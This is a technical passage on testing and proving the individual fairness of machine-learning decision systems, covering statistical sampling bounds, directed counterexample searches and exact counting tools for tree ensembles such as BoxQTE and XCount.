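VeriFair would eventually return "false" for an unfair system, but slowly. With a score of 1%, it would need about 72,000 draws at 99% confidence before its estimate exceeded its margin of error. A single discriminatory input is enough to prove the system unfair, and random sampling finds the first one after 100 draws on average.

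A claim such as "the score is below 0.1%" does not have this problem, unless the true score happens to be 0.1%. Still, the number of hit-free tests required at 99% confidence depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Hit-free tests to show a score below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| Zero-hit bound, number fixed in advance | 4,603 |
| Hoeffding's inequality, number fixed in advance | 2.6 million |
| VeriFair's inequality, checks after every test | 7.4 million |

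Most of the difference comes from Hoeffding's inequality rather than from checking. The inequality allows for the most variable case, in which half of the draws are hits, so the number of tests grows with 1/*ε*² instead of 1/*ε*. The freedom to stop at any time then multiplies the number by only 2.8.

A newer approach makes repeated checking much more efficient. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents tests in which an imaginary sceptic starts with $1 and bets on each new pair of decisions, at odds that give her no expected profit if the system is fair. In that case, her money has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, however often she checks. She rejects the claim of fairness if her money reaches $100, but falling short of $100 does not prove the claim.

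Chugg and colleagues test group fairness, but we can use the same idea to bet against the claim that the causal score is 0.1% or more. Suppose we start with $1, each draw without a hit multiplies the money by 1/0.999, and a hit loses everything. If the claim is true, the bet makes no profit on average. After 4,603 draws without a hit, the $1 has become $100, so the tester gets the result in the top row of the table and may check after every draw. A more cautious bettor who keeps half the money after a hit needs 9,204 draws to reach $100 without a hit, or about 10,590 with one hit.

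### Small groups

An overall bound only weakly limits the score for a group that makes up a small part of the inputs. For a causal score, such a group must be defined by an unprotected feature, like working in fishing, because each equivalence class includes every race or sex. In the worst case, all the discriminating classes lie within one group, and its score can be as high as the overall bound divided by the group's share of the inputs.

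| Group's share of inputs | Highest score within the group if the overall score is 0.01% | Draws from the group among 46,050 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | about 4,600 |
| 1% | 1% | about 460 |
| 0.1% | 10% | about 46 |
| 0.01% | 100% | about 5 |

The last column shows why. A hit-free sample of 46,050 contains only about 46 draws from a group with a share of 0.1%, and those draws alone give an upper bound of 9.5% for that group. To lower the group's bound to 0.01%, a tester would need to draw 46,050 classes from the group itself. This is easy for a tester who invents the inputs, but an auditor who depends on records may not have that many.

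Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, address the harder problem of computing bounds for many overlapping groups at once from a fixed set of records. They warn that parity between a few groups does not rule out large disparities in smaller ones. Their method uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing records to see how much the estimates vary. The method records the largest error across all the groups in each new sample, then sets the bounds wide enough to cover nearly all of these largest errors. Because estimation errors for overlapping groups tend to rise and fall together, this can give tighter bounds than a separate correction for each group.

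Small groups are also a problem here, because their estimates vary so much that they would dominate the largest error and make every bound useless. Cherian and Candès therefore scale each error by the size of the group, and for the smallest groups they replace the group's own variability with a more stable figure. In one demonstration with synthetic data, they bound how often prediction ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time actually do. The bounds cover all 1,275 intervals with endpoints on a grid of 51 points between 0 and 5. With 95% confidence, the ranges contain the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1, and at least 83.0% of the time in every interval of length 2.

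They also examined COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people in 58 groups formed by race, gender and age. In that analysis, the method flags groups whose false alarm rate is more than five percentage points above average. It guarantees only that no more than 10% of the flags are expected to be wrong, a looser standard than the one they use to certify that a group is treated well.

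These guarantees hold in large samples. The bootstrap works poorly for a causal test without hits, because every resample from a record of zeros is also all zeros. The basic bootstrap would then give an upper bound of zero, the same mistake as in Themis's stopping rule. For hit-free tests, the exact zero-hit bound is safer, with the accepted risk divided among the groups. Guaranteeing with 99% confidence that all 1,275 groups have scores below 0.1% takes about 11,750 hit-free draws in each group.

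### A change of population

The bound also depends on how the tester weighted the inputs. If deployment gives some inputs up to *r* times as much weight as the test did, the score can be up to *r* times as high. With *r* = 1,000, a bound of 0.01% becomes a bound of 10%.

*Near-Linear Regimes for One-Sided Distribution-Free Junta Testing* (2019) contains a function whose causal discrimination score depends on the population. The function returns yes whenever its first input is no, and otherwise copies its second input. If the second input is the protected attribute, the score is 50% when all input combinations are equally common, 0% when the first input is always no, and 100% when the first input is always yes.

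Large ratios are normal when a tester draws random combinations from a schema. Suppose a schema has a billion classes and a lender's customers fall into only 50,000 of them, equally often. Each of those classes then has 20,000 times as much weight in practice as in the test. A bound of 0.01% allows 100,000 discriminating classes, twice as many as the customers occupy, so the 46,050 tests prove nothing about the lender's customers.

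The remedy is to sample the equivalence classes of real applicants. The bound then applies to the population those applicants came from, as long as that population and the system stay the same. Chugg and colleagues extend their betting test to models and populations that change over time, and Bastani and colleagues suggest running VeriFair on real applicants as they arrive. An unfair system could still be in use for some time before either method detected it.

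### A tiny error probability

Bastani and colleagues argue that an error probability of 10⁻¹⁰ is small enough for practical purposes. The chance of winning the Powerball lottery is about thirty times as high, at roughly 3 × 10⁻⁹. Their argument is reasonable because a formal proof also depends on software and hardware that can fail, and it would be hard to show that a complicated verifier has less than a one-in-ten-billion chance of a relevant bug. For a claim such as "the approval rates differ by less than five points", a sample with an error probability this small is about as convincing as a proof.

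But a sampled result has two small numbers, and this argument concerns only one of them. The error probability *δ* is the chance that the procedure gives a wrong verdict. The tolerance *ε* is the share of violations the system may contain even when the verdict is right.

| Hit-free tests needed | Score below 1% | Score below 0.1% | Score below 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *δ* = 1% | 459 | 4,603 | 4.6 million |
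| *δ* = 10⁻¹⁰ | 2,292 | 23,015 | 23 million |

Reducing *δ* by a factor of 100 million takes only five times as many tests, because the number of tests depends on the logarithm of *δ*. Reducing *ε* by a factor of 1,000 takes 1,000 times as many. A vendor can therefore advertise an impressive *δ* after relatively few extra tests. With 23,015 clean tests, it can truthfully quote an error probability of one in ten billion for a system that discriminates in 900,000 of its billion classes.

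The error probability is also easy to misread. Bastani and colleagues describe 10⁻¹⁰ as the probability that a program their tool has verified as fair is actually unfair. Strictly, it is the probability that the random draws cause the tool to misjudge a given program. The difference matters more at ordinary confidence levels. If a regulator runs 459 tests on each of 1,000 systems that all have a score of 1%, about ten systems will pass, and all ten certificates will be wrong.

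## Searching for counterexamples on purpose

Suppose a lender adds up income and savings, each between $0 and $100,000, and approves men whose total is at least $100,000 and women whose total is at least $100,010. Sex changes the decision for about 0.01% of all combinations. A tester who draws applicants at random needs 10,000 draws, on average, to find the first counterexample.

A tester who searches for the savings level where the lender's decision changes needs at most 14 pairs to find a counterexample. At an income of $37,000, the lender refuses both the man and the woman if they have no savings and approves both if they have $100,000. It also refuses both at the midpoint, $50,000, so the change lies between $50,000 and $100,000, and the tester tries $75,000 next. Each midpoint either is a counterexample or halves the interval. The interval always contains both cutoffs, which are $10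 apart, so it can be halved at most 13 times before a midpoint falls between them.

This is a directed search, which uses earlier answers or the system's internals to choose the next test. It doesn't contradict the rule that a tester may have to examine nearly every class, because it relies on a regularity, namely that more savings never hurt an applicant. A program with one arbitrary exception lacks such a regularity, but trained models often have one. In many of them, the protected attribute shifts a score slightly, so it changes the decision only near the boundary between yes and no.

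### Starting from a known hit

Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, presented Aequitas, a tool that searches the neighbourhood of each hit:

1. Draw random inputs, try every combination of protected values for each, and keep the hits.
2. Take a hit and raise or lower one unprotected feature by one unit.
3. Try every combination of protected values again, and record any counterexample.
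4. Make the features and directions that have produced hits more likely to be chosen, and repeat from step 2.

The method works because small changes to an input rarely change a model's output. If a model gives a positive prediction for a man who works 40 hours a week and a negative one for an otherwise identical woman, it will probably do the same at 41 hours. For one neural network trained on census data, Aequitas collected 10,000 discriminatory inputs in 208 seconds, while random testing took 6,157 seconds.

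However, Aequitas still relies on random draws to find its first counterexample, and only then helps find more. For the lender with the $10 gap, it would need about 10,000 draws to find the first one.

Udeshi and colleagues claim that if the tool finds no discriminatory input, the model is "fair with high probability". They support this with a graph that assumes 1% of inputs are discriminatory, so 1,000 random draws almost always include at least one. If the share is one in a billion, 1,000 draws include none 99.9999% of the time.

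### Following the gradient

A neural network's gradient shows how strongly, and in which direction, a small change to each input feature would move the output. ADF, the tool that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, uses gradients to reach the decision boundary, so it needs white-box access.

ADF starts from a real record, finds the version with different protected values whose output differs most from the original, and computes the gradient for both. Where the two gradients have the same sign for an unprotected feature, ADF moves that feature one step in the same direction in both records, so that the pair still differs only in protected attributes. It checks for a counterexample after each step and takes up to ten steps.

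Once ADF finds a counterexample, it uses the gradient the opposite way. It is now more likely to change features with little influence on the output, because changing them is likely to leave both decisions unchanged. In the paper's example, reducing weekly working hours from 41 to 40 gives a second counterexample.

On a census network with gender as the protected attribute, ADF found counterexamples from 334 of 1,000 starting records, while Aequitas's random phase found 37 in 1,000 draws. The comparison favours ADF somewhat, because ADF can test several inputs per starting record. Gradient searches like ADF can get stuck where the network's output is nearly flat.

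For models without usable gradients, *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018) combines a simple local approximation of the model with a constraint solver. On four benchmarks, switching off the directed part of the search cut its average success rate from 43.9% to 25.2%.

### Solving for a different path

Concolic testing (from "concrete" and "symbolic") runs a program on an actual input and records the condition that decided each branch. It then reverses one of those conditions, uses an SMT solver to find an input that satisfies the new set of conditions, and runs the program on that input.

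A test at ages 30 and 55 missed the discrimination in the program that approves everyone aged 18 to 77 except women aged 36 to 39. Suppose the program's code first checks whether the applicant is a woman, then whether she is at least 36, then whether she is at most 39.

| Run | Input | How the tester got it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | man, 30 | starting input | approve |
| 2 | woman, 30 | reversed "not a woman" | approve |
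| 3 | woman, 36 | reversed "under 36" | refuse |
| 4 | man, 36 | changed sex only | approve |

Runs 3 and 4 are a counterexample. The size of the age range made no difference because the solver worked directly from the condition in the code.

Many neural networks also have branches of this kind. A common type of hidden unit, called a ReLU, outputs its weighted sum if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Each unit is therefore a branch, and a path is one combination of active and inactive units.

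### PyFair and the 25 networks

Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, apply the method in two ways. The simpler way uses an existing tool, PyCT, which takes one record at a time and lets the solver change only the protected attribute. Their own tool, PyFair, lets the solver choose every value in the record. Like Fairify, it compares two copies of the network whose inputs differ only in the protected attributes. It joins the copies into a single "dual network" that outputs 1 if their decisions differ, so any input that produces a 1 is a counterexample.

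The experiments use networks trained on census, bank marketing and credit data, largely from the benchmark for Fairify.

| | PyCT, one record at a time | PyFair, dual network |
|---|---|---|
| Protected attributes | one | two or three together |
| Networks tested | 25 | 17 |
| Networks with a counterexample | 23 | 15 |
| Fastest success | 33 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Median success | 5.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
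| Slowest success | 10 hours | 11.4 hours |

Fairify found counterexamples in 19 of the 25 networks, with a limit of 30 minutes per network. PyCT found them in five networks where Fairify did not, though two of those took more than 30 minutes, and it failed to find any in one network where Fairify did.

The clearest evidence for directed search comes from four of the bank networks. Huang and colleagues also estimated each network's bias by repeatedly sampling 100 records and changing the protected attribute at random. The estimate was 0% for these four, but PyCT found a counterexample in each after trying between 13 and 590 records. Some of this advantage may be because the random test tried one new age per record, while the solver could look for any age that changed the answer.

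Networks that developers had already tried to repair also had counterexamples. One census network had a sampled bias of 9.33%. Retraining it on counterexamples from ADF and a related tool produced three new versions with biases between 1.00% and 2.61%, but PyFair still found a counterexample in each.

### When finding none is a proof

Huang and colleagues warn that a run without a counterexample "is not automatically a fairness proof". For example, PyCT tried 1,500 records over 14.5 hours on one of their credit networks without finding a counterexample. PyFair also found none in about half an hour, but Fairify reported one for the same network.

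The search amounts to a proof under two conditions. First, the formulas given to the solver must exactly match the network's calculations, its decision rule and the allowed inputs. Second, the tool must show, for every path through the dual network, either that no input can follow it or that the two decisions agree on it. The final yes-or-no comparison also counts as a branch, so all inputs on one complete path get the same pair of decisions, and running one of them shows whether the decisions agree for the whole path.

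The search is difficult because there are so many paths, or combinations of active and inactive units. A network with 50 ReLU units has up to 2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵ of them, and its dual network has up to 10³⁰. Many of these combinations are impossible, but the solver has to prove that. If it stops at a time limit, the paths it has not reached remain unverified.

Huang and colleagues tested whether PyFair could prove the fairness of five credit networks that they had made fair by cutting every connection from the age input. PyFair proved two of them fair within its 1,800-second limit, one in 40 seconds and the other in 1,798. The other three runs were inconclusive, even though it is obvious from the weights that these networks ignore age.

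### Using relations between features

Most search tools change the unprotected features without accounting for how they relate to the protected one. Du and Chen (2025) argue in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* that this wastes tests. In census data, for example, they find that age interacts much more with marital status than with education in determining a network's prediction.

The CausalFT framework works on top of an existing search tool. It uses the training data to estimate which features the protected attribute directly influences, and selects the one it influences most. The search then starts from pairs that may differ in both the protected attribute and the selected feature, such as age and marital status, and changes only the other features. The two members of a counterexample must differ only in age, so if they also differ in marital status, CausalFT afterwards looks for a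 partner that differs only in age. About 24% of the generated pairs needed this repair, and it succeeded for about 81% of those.

Du and Chen combined CausalFT with six search tools and tested four kinds of model on eight data sets. Adding CausalFT improved the results in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons (93%). In one example they highlight, the number of discriminatory inputs among 10,000 generated rose from 3,020 to 3,440. Choosing the second feature by causal analysis beat choosing it by correlation in 64% of comparisons, and most of the rest showed no clear difference.

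Only a third of the 1,296 comparisons are based on the number of discriminatory inputs found. The others measure gaps between groups among the generated inputs, and these gaps depend on where the search looked as well as on the model. The gains in discriminatory inputs are also often smaller than in the highlighted example. For ADF on one census network with gender protected, the number rose from 2,720 to 2,840. This seems useful to a tester who wants many counterexamples, but it matters less to someone who needs only one.

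### Why a hit rate is not a score

The lender with the $10 gap has a causal score of about 0.01%. Suppose a search runs 900 of its 1,000 tests at totals between $99,995 and $100,015, and the other 100 at random. Half of the totals in that $20 range lie between the two cutoffs, so the search gets about 450 hits. Its hit rate is about 45%, roughly 4,500 times the causal score.

If women instead need $10,000 more than men, the score rises to 9.5%, about 950 times as high. The same search has a hit rate of only 68%, so the hit rate mostly reflects how well the search chose its tests.

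The six census classifiers that Udeshi and colleagues tested show the same problem. The middle column gives the causal score for gender that they estimated from random inputs.

| Classifier | Estimated score | Hit rate of directed search |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 8.84% | 35.0% |
| Ensemble | 7.73% | 37.9% |
| Support vector machine designed to be fair | 3.86% | 70.3% |
| Decision tree | 0.48% | 6.7% |
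| Neural network | 0.39% | 2.9% |
| Standard support vector machine | 0.33% | 1.2% |

The classifier designed to be fair has the highest hit rate but only the third-highest score, so hit rates are unreliable even for ranking systems. They also depend on the tool. On the census network with gender as the protected attribute, 9% of the distinct inputs that Aequitas generated were discriminatory, compared with 18% for ADF.

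Directed tests can contribute to an estimate if the tester knows what share of all inputs they represent. In the example, totals in the $20 range make up 0.02% of all combinations, and half of them are hits, which gives the correct 0.01%. But when a search chooses each test based on the result of the last one, the tester usually doesn't know that share, so the hits prove that the system discriminates but can't be used to estimate how often.

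### The objection that these people do not exist

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, object that search tools often generate people unlike anyone in the real data, such as a 10-year-old who gets a loan, so their results misrepresent how fair a model is in practice. ADF's worked example has this weakness because ADF keeps each feature within its allowed range but treats countries as numbers. One step in the example changes a record with no country of origin to the country with the highest code.

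*Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) accepts that unrealistic pairs can overstate discrimination and suggests adding constraints, such as a minimum age for married people. These constraints are especially important for solvers, which may otherwise return impossible combinations.

Xiao and colleagues instead generate more realistic records. They train a generator on real data to turn lists of random numbers into plausible records. They then find roughly where the tested model's decision changes among those lists and generate test cases there. Compared with six other tools, theirs produced records that resembled the real data about 20% more closely, and it found about nine times as many discriminatory inputs. Making test cases more realistic therefore need not reduce the number of discriminatory inputs found. However, their measure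 of realism compares the distributions of features and the relations between pairs of features, so a set of records can score well even if some of them describe impossible people.

A more direct remedy is to start from a real record and change only the protected attribute, as PyCT does. The result can still be odd, for example if the new age doesn't fit the person's work history, but everything else describes someone in the data. Du and Chen say they pair every generated input with a record from the test data, which would have the same effect. But their German credit data leave only 300 test records, so with two genders such pairs could include at most 600 different people. The reported hit rates imply more than 3,000, so the pairing was apparently looser than described.

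Whether a counterexample must be realistic depends on the claim. If a vendor says that its system is causally fair for every combination in the schema, even an implausible counterexample from that schema refutes the claim. If the claim covers only plausible applicants, the tester should write down what counts as plausible before the search. Otherwise, the vendor can dismiss any counterexample as unrealistic.

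### Choosing between random and directed tests

Random tests are better for measuring the discrimination score, because only they give an estimate or an upper confidence bound without further assumptions. To find a counterexample, a directed search is better. With black-box access, a tester can, for example, search near inputs already found to show discrimination, or repeatedly halve the interval between an input that gets a yes and one that gets a no. Gradient-based search and concolic testing require access to the model itself.

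It makes sense to start with random tests, which are quick and give a bound on the score even if they find no counterexamples. Any counterexamples they do find can serve as starting points for a local search. If they find none, the tester can start a directed search from real records near the decision boundary. Results from the random tests should be kept separate from those of the later searches, because adding counterexamples from the searches to the random sample would inflate the estimated score.

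Both are worth running before attempting a proof. A single counterexample from either rules out a proof of fairness for that set of inputs and can save hours of solver time. On the 23 networks where PyCT found a counterexample, a verifier could only have failed or found one itself. If the counterexample describes an impossible person, the input set needs another constraint, which is much better to discover before a long proof.

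## Proving or counting discrimination in tree ensembles

After the searches, a tester with white-box access can attempt a proof. Ensembles of decision trees are among the easiest trained models to prove properties of, because they divide the inputs into finitely many boxes with one output each. The two common kinds are random forests, which average the outputs of their trees, and gradient-boosted trees, which add them.

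### Two trees worked by hand

Suppose a lender's applicants are men and women with incomes from $0 to $100,000. Two trees assign each applicant points, and the lender approves anyone whose total is above zero.

- Tree 1 gives −3 points for an income under $30,000 and +1 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives a man +1. It gives a woman −2 if her income is under $40,000 and +1 otherwise.

Tree 1 has two endpoints and tree 2 has three, which makes six combinations. One is impossible, because no woman earns both less than $30,000 and at least $40,000. The other five are the boxes:

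| Box | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Total | Decision | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men under $30,000 | −3 | +1 | −2 | refuse | 15% |
| Men at $30,000 or more | +1 | +1 | +2 | approve | 35% |
| Women under $30,000 | −3 | −2 | −5 | refuse | 15% |
| Women from $30,000 to just under $40,000 | +1 | −2 | −1 | refuse | 5% |
| Women at $40,000 or more | +1 | +1 | +2 | approve | 30% |

To find all the discrimination, we compare each box of men with each box of women that gets the opposite decision, and check whether their incomes overlap. The approved men overlap with the refused women between $30,000 and $40,000. The refused men and the approved women have no income in common. These comparisons cover every income, so sex changes the decision for exactly 10% of inputs, and the causal discrimination score is 0.10.

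### Deciding and counting

Fifty trees with eight leaves each have 8⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁵ leaf combinations. Most are impossible, but a tool has to determine which ones. The difficulty depends on whether the tester wants to know if any counterexample exists or to count the equivalence classes that contain one.

Deciding whether a tree ensemble discriminates is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Here the evidence is a counterexample to fairness, which takes two runs of the model to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

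*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether a tree ensemble is sensitive to protected features is NP-hard, even with a single protected feature and trees limited to three questions. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to trees limited to one question. Its proof uses the well-known hard subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the whole numbers on a list add up to a given target.

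We can turn a subset-sum puzzle, such as whether some of the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13 add up to 16, into a tree ensemble. Each number gets a tree that adds that many points if a particular yes-or-no feature is "yes" and nothing otherwise. A last tree reads the protected attribute and adds either −16.5 or −15.5. The ensemble outputs "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative. If the chosen numbers added up to 15, the totals would be −1.5 and −0.5, so the output would be "no" for both values of the protected attribute. If they added up to 17, the totals would be 0.5 and 1.5, and the output would be "yes" for both. Only a sum of exactly 16 gives −0.5 and 0.5, which makes the output depend on the protected attribute. The ensemble therefore discriminates exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast test for discrimination would solve every such puzzle fast.

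This puzzle has two solutions, 3 + 13 and 3 + 5 + 8, so 2 of the 16 equivalence classes are mixed and the score is 12.5%. A tester who only has to decide whether a solution exists can stop at the first one, but computing the score requires the number of solutions. Counting problems like this belong to #P (pronounced "sharp P"). *Engineering an Efficient Approximate DNF-Counter* (Soos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) defines #P as the class of counting problems for the decision problems in NP. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P.

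The construction that Ahmad and colleagues use for the decision problem also shows that counting mixed classes is #P-hard. They turn a logical formula into an ensemble in which each assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula produces exactly one mixed class. Counting the mixed classes would therefore also count the satisfying assignments, which is a standard #P-hard problem.

Proving or counting discrimination is easy for a single tree. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied a related count, the share of inputs that keep a model's decision when some features are fixed. Computing it is fast for one tree but #P-complete for an ensemble. Limiting the number of trees often makes such questions easy, but limiting only their size does not. Two trees with 1,000 endpoints each have at most a million combinations of endpoints, which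 a computer can check one by one.

Hardness results describe the worst case, and trained models are often much easier to check. Varshney and colleagues' tool, SViM, decides whether a counterexample exists for ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8 (at most eight tests on any path). It writes two copies of the ensemble as linear inequalities over yes-or-no variables. Much of its speed comes from endpoints whose paths never test the protected attribute. Either both copies reach such an endpoint or neither does, so its points cancel out when SViM compares the two totals.

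If a counterexample exists, SViM returns a single pair of inputs, which may not resemble real applicants. Varshney and colleagues therefore offer one option that prioritizes pairs typical of the training data and another that excludes regions without any training data from the search. If SViM finds no counterexample with the second option, that result applies only to the remaining inputs.

### BoxQTE

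One counterexample does not tell a developer how much of the input space is affected. BoxQTE, the tool that Zhao and colleagues presented in 2025, measures the whole affected share. They report the share of inputs treated fairly, so the causal score is 1 minus their figure. BoxQTE works as follows:

1. It writes the ensemble as constraints for an SMT solver. For each endpoint of each tree, a constraint states that an input within certain ranges gets a certain number of points. BoxQTE writes these constraints twice, once for each member of a pair.
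2. It adds the requirement that the pair is a counterexample.
3. It picks a box for the first member and asks the solver for a second member. The solution reveals which box the second member is in.
4. It works out which part of the first box can reach the second box through a change to protected attributes alone. This part is where the two boxes overlap on the unprotected features, so one solution can settle a region with millions of inputs.
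5. It excludes the second box and asks again, until the solver proves that no partner is left.
6. It adds the size of the first box to the share checked, adds the size of its discriminatory parts to the share found, and goes on to the next box.

At every moment the tool has two bounds on the score:

share found ≤ causal score ≤ share found + share not yet checked.

For the lender with two trees, the bounds develop like this if BoxQTE takes the largest boxes first:

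| Box just finished | Share checked | Share found | Bounds on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% to 100% |
| Men at $30,000 or more | 35% | 5% | 5% to 70% |
| Women at $40,000 or more | 65% | 5% | 5% to 40% |
| Men under $30,000 | 80% | 5% | 5% to 25% |
| Women under $30,000 | 95% | 5% | 5% to 10% |
| Women from $30,000 to just under $40,000 | 100% | 10% | 10% |

A tester can stop at any row and report its bounds. These bounds have no probability of error, unlike the upper confidence bound from a random sample. For a causally fair ensemble, the lower bound would stay at 0 and the upper bound would reach 0 only with the last box. A tester who only wants to know whether the score is zero can skip the boxes and give the solver the constraints from steps 1 and 2. If the solver proves that the constraints have no solution, the ensemble is causally fair.

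### Results for 50 trees

Zhao and colleagues trained one model on each of five data sets with XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees. Each model had 50 trees of depth 3. BoxQTE computed the exact score in all ten cases, with a limit of ten minutes and up to 17 tasks in parallel. The last two columns show how many discriminatory inputs the testing tool Themis and three directed ones (AFT, ExpGA and SG) found in an hour.

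| Data | Protected attribute | Causal score | BoxQTE's time | Found by Themis | Found by the best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | age | 8.17% | 102 s | 2,257 | 155,892 |
| COMPAS | race | 2.85% | 34 s | 1,140 | 15,754 |
| German credit | gender | 2.19% | 31 s | 2,455 | 142,362 |
| COMPAS | gender | 1.46% | 34 s | 1,678 | 3,793 |
| Census income | age | 0.36% | 26 s | 91 | 94,328 |
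| Law school | race | 0.09% | 226 s | 75 | 18,481 |
| German credit | age | 0.04% | 27 s | 12 | 1,930 |
| Census income | race | 0 | under 0.1 s | 0 | 0 |
| Census income | gender | 0 | under 0.1 s | 0 | 0 |
| Law school | gender | 0 | under 0.1 s | 0 | 0 |

(One table in the paper labels the protected attribute as age in the COMPAS and law school rows given here as race, but the running times match the rows for race in another.)

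The three zeros are proofs. They came quickly, probably because the trees never split on the attribute. If so, checking the trees' splits would prove the same thing.

In the law school model, AFT and SG found no discriminatory inputs for race in an hour, although the score was 0.09%, or about one in every 1,100 random inputs. Themis, which samples at random, found 75. A directed search can therefore miss discrimination that a random sample would reveal.

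Once BoxQTE has mapped the discriminatory regions, it can draw any number of examples from them. For age in the credit model, it produced 999,987 different examples in about half a minute. Comparing this with the results of the four testing tools is hardly fair, because BoxQTE analyzes the trees directly, while those tools only run the model.

A stricter comparison is with CegarQuant, a rival method that Zhao and colleagues wrote using ideas from tools for neural networks. It uses the solver to check whether a region contains a counterexample and, if so, splits the region in two and checks again. This gives only an upper bound on the causal score. BoxQTE finished all 25 problems, in 131 seconds on average, while the best version of CegarQuant finished nine. Those nine were all among the ten problems in the table, which measure the plain causal score, and CegarQuant was faster on three of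 them, so the two methods are fairly close on that score. BoxQTE's large advantage came from the other 15 problems, which also let unprotected numeric features vary by up to a tenth of their range.

Taking large boxes first hardly changes the total time, but it tightens the bounds sooner. In one run, the bounds were 0.014 apart after 250 seconds, compared with 0.605 when BoxQTE took the boxes in no particular order. This helps most with large models, where a tester may have to stop early. The work grows with the number of pairs of boxes, and the number of boxes typically grows exponentially with the number of trees. Zhao and colleagues identify this growth as the main problem to work on, and their results do not show how BoxQTE would perform on hundreds of deep trees.

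### XCount

XCount, the tool that Naik and colleagues presented in 2026, counts regions. A region is one cell of the grid formed by all the thresholds in the ensemble. It works in five steps:

1. **Thresholds become yes-or-no variables.** The lender's two income thresholds become "under $30,000" and "under $40,000". A yes to the first implies a yes to the second, so two thresholds allow three patterns of answers, one for each income range.
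2. **The problem is split by protected values.** Each subproblem fixes two patterns for the protected attribute, such as "woman" and "man", and removes every branch of the trees that these patterns rule out.
3. **Each pruned tree becomes a decision diagram.** This is a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in numbers and stores identical parts only once. XCount subtracts one pattern's diagram from the other's, tree by tree, and adds up the differences.
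4. **The differences become a count.** XCount marks the endpoints where the difference exceeds a chosen gap *G*. It can then count exactly how many combinations of the other features lead to a marked endpoint.
5. **The counts are merged.** With three age ranges, for example, a region in the middle range can appear in the subproblem with the younger range and again in the one with the older range, so adding the counts would include it twice.

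For merging, XCount adapts Pepin, the method of Soos and colleagues. Pepin keeps a random sample in which each region appears *p* times on average. When a new subproblem arrives, Pepin deletes every sampled region that belongs to it, then draws regions from it at the same rate. If the sample gets too big, Pepin discards about half of it and halves *p*. The final estimate is the size of the sample divided by *p*.

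Suppose two subproblems have 1,000 regions each and share 400, so the true total is 1,600. With *p* = 1/4, the sample holds about 250 regions after the first subproblem. The second removes about 100 of them and adds about 250. That leaves about 400 regions, and dividing by 1/4 gives an estimate of about 1,600.

### Four answers for one lender

XCount counts regions where the total changes by more than *G* when at most *d* of the protected attribute's yes-or-no variables change, rather than counting changed decisions. Ahmad and colleagues justify the gap by arguing that a swing from 10.1 to −9.9 points, from a near-certain yes to a near-certain no, is more worrying than one from −1.1 to 0.7. But this count measures something different from the causal score, as the lender with two trees shows. The lender's thresholds give three income ranges for each sex, or six regions.

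| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of inputs where sex changes the decision (BoxQTE) | 10% |
| Regions where sex changes the decision | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Regions where sex changes the total by more than 2 points (XCount, *G* = 2) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Regions where sex changes the total by more than 4 points (XCount, *G* = 4) | 0 of 6 |

With *G* = 2, XCount includes people who earn under $30,000, because men in that group get −2 points and women get −5, even though the lender refuses all of them. With *G* = 4, it returns zero for a lender that refuses women it would approve if they were men.

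Moving the lender's thresholds to $5,000 and $95,000 would leave all three region counts unchanged but raise the share of affected inputs from 10% to 90%. Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use XCount to check compliance with a rule that at most 1% of the input space may be sensitive. That would work only if every region contained the same share of inputs, or if someone weighted each region by its share.

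The limit *d* matters when the protected attribute has several thresholds. Suppose an ensemble adds one point each time an applicant passes one of five age thresholds. The oldest applicants get five points more than the youngest, but XCount with *d* = 1 compares only neighbouring age ranges, which differ by one point, so with *G* = 2 the count is zero. Setting *d* = 5 would reveal the difference but require solving 30 subproblems instead of 10.

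### What the guarantee covers

XCount provably returns an estimate between (1 − *ε*) and (1 + *ε*) times the true count with probability at least 1 − *δ*. In the experiments, *ε* and *δ* were both 0.1, so each estimate had at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count.

This error is relative to the true count, however small that count is. Random testing cannot guarantee this with a fixed number of samples, because it samples from all inputs, and when violations are rare nearly all of its samples miss them. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) describes the same difficulty in counting the solutions of logical formulas, where random guesses may never find a solution. The remedy, which goes back to Karp and Luby in the 1980s, is to sample from sets that contain only solutions. XCount can do this because it has already built diagrams of the violations from the trees.

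| True share of sensitive regions | Random draws for an error of at most 10% in nine runs out of ten |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 2,400 |
| 0.1% | about 270,000 |
| One in a billion | about 270 billion |

XCount keeps a sample of at most about 6,600 regions in all three cases. Building the diagrams takes the most computing resources and can exhaust the computer's memory before any sampling starts.

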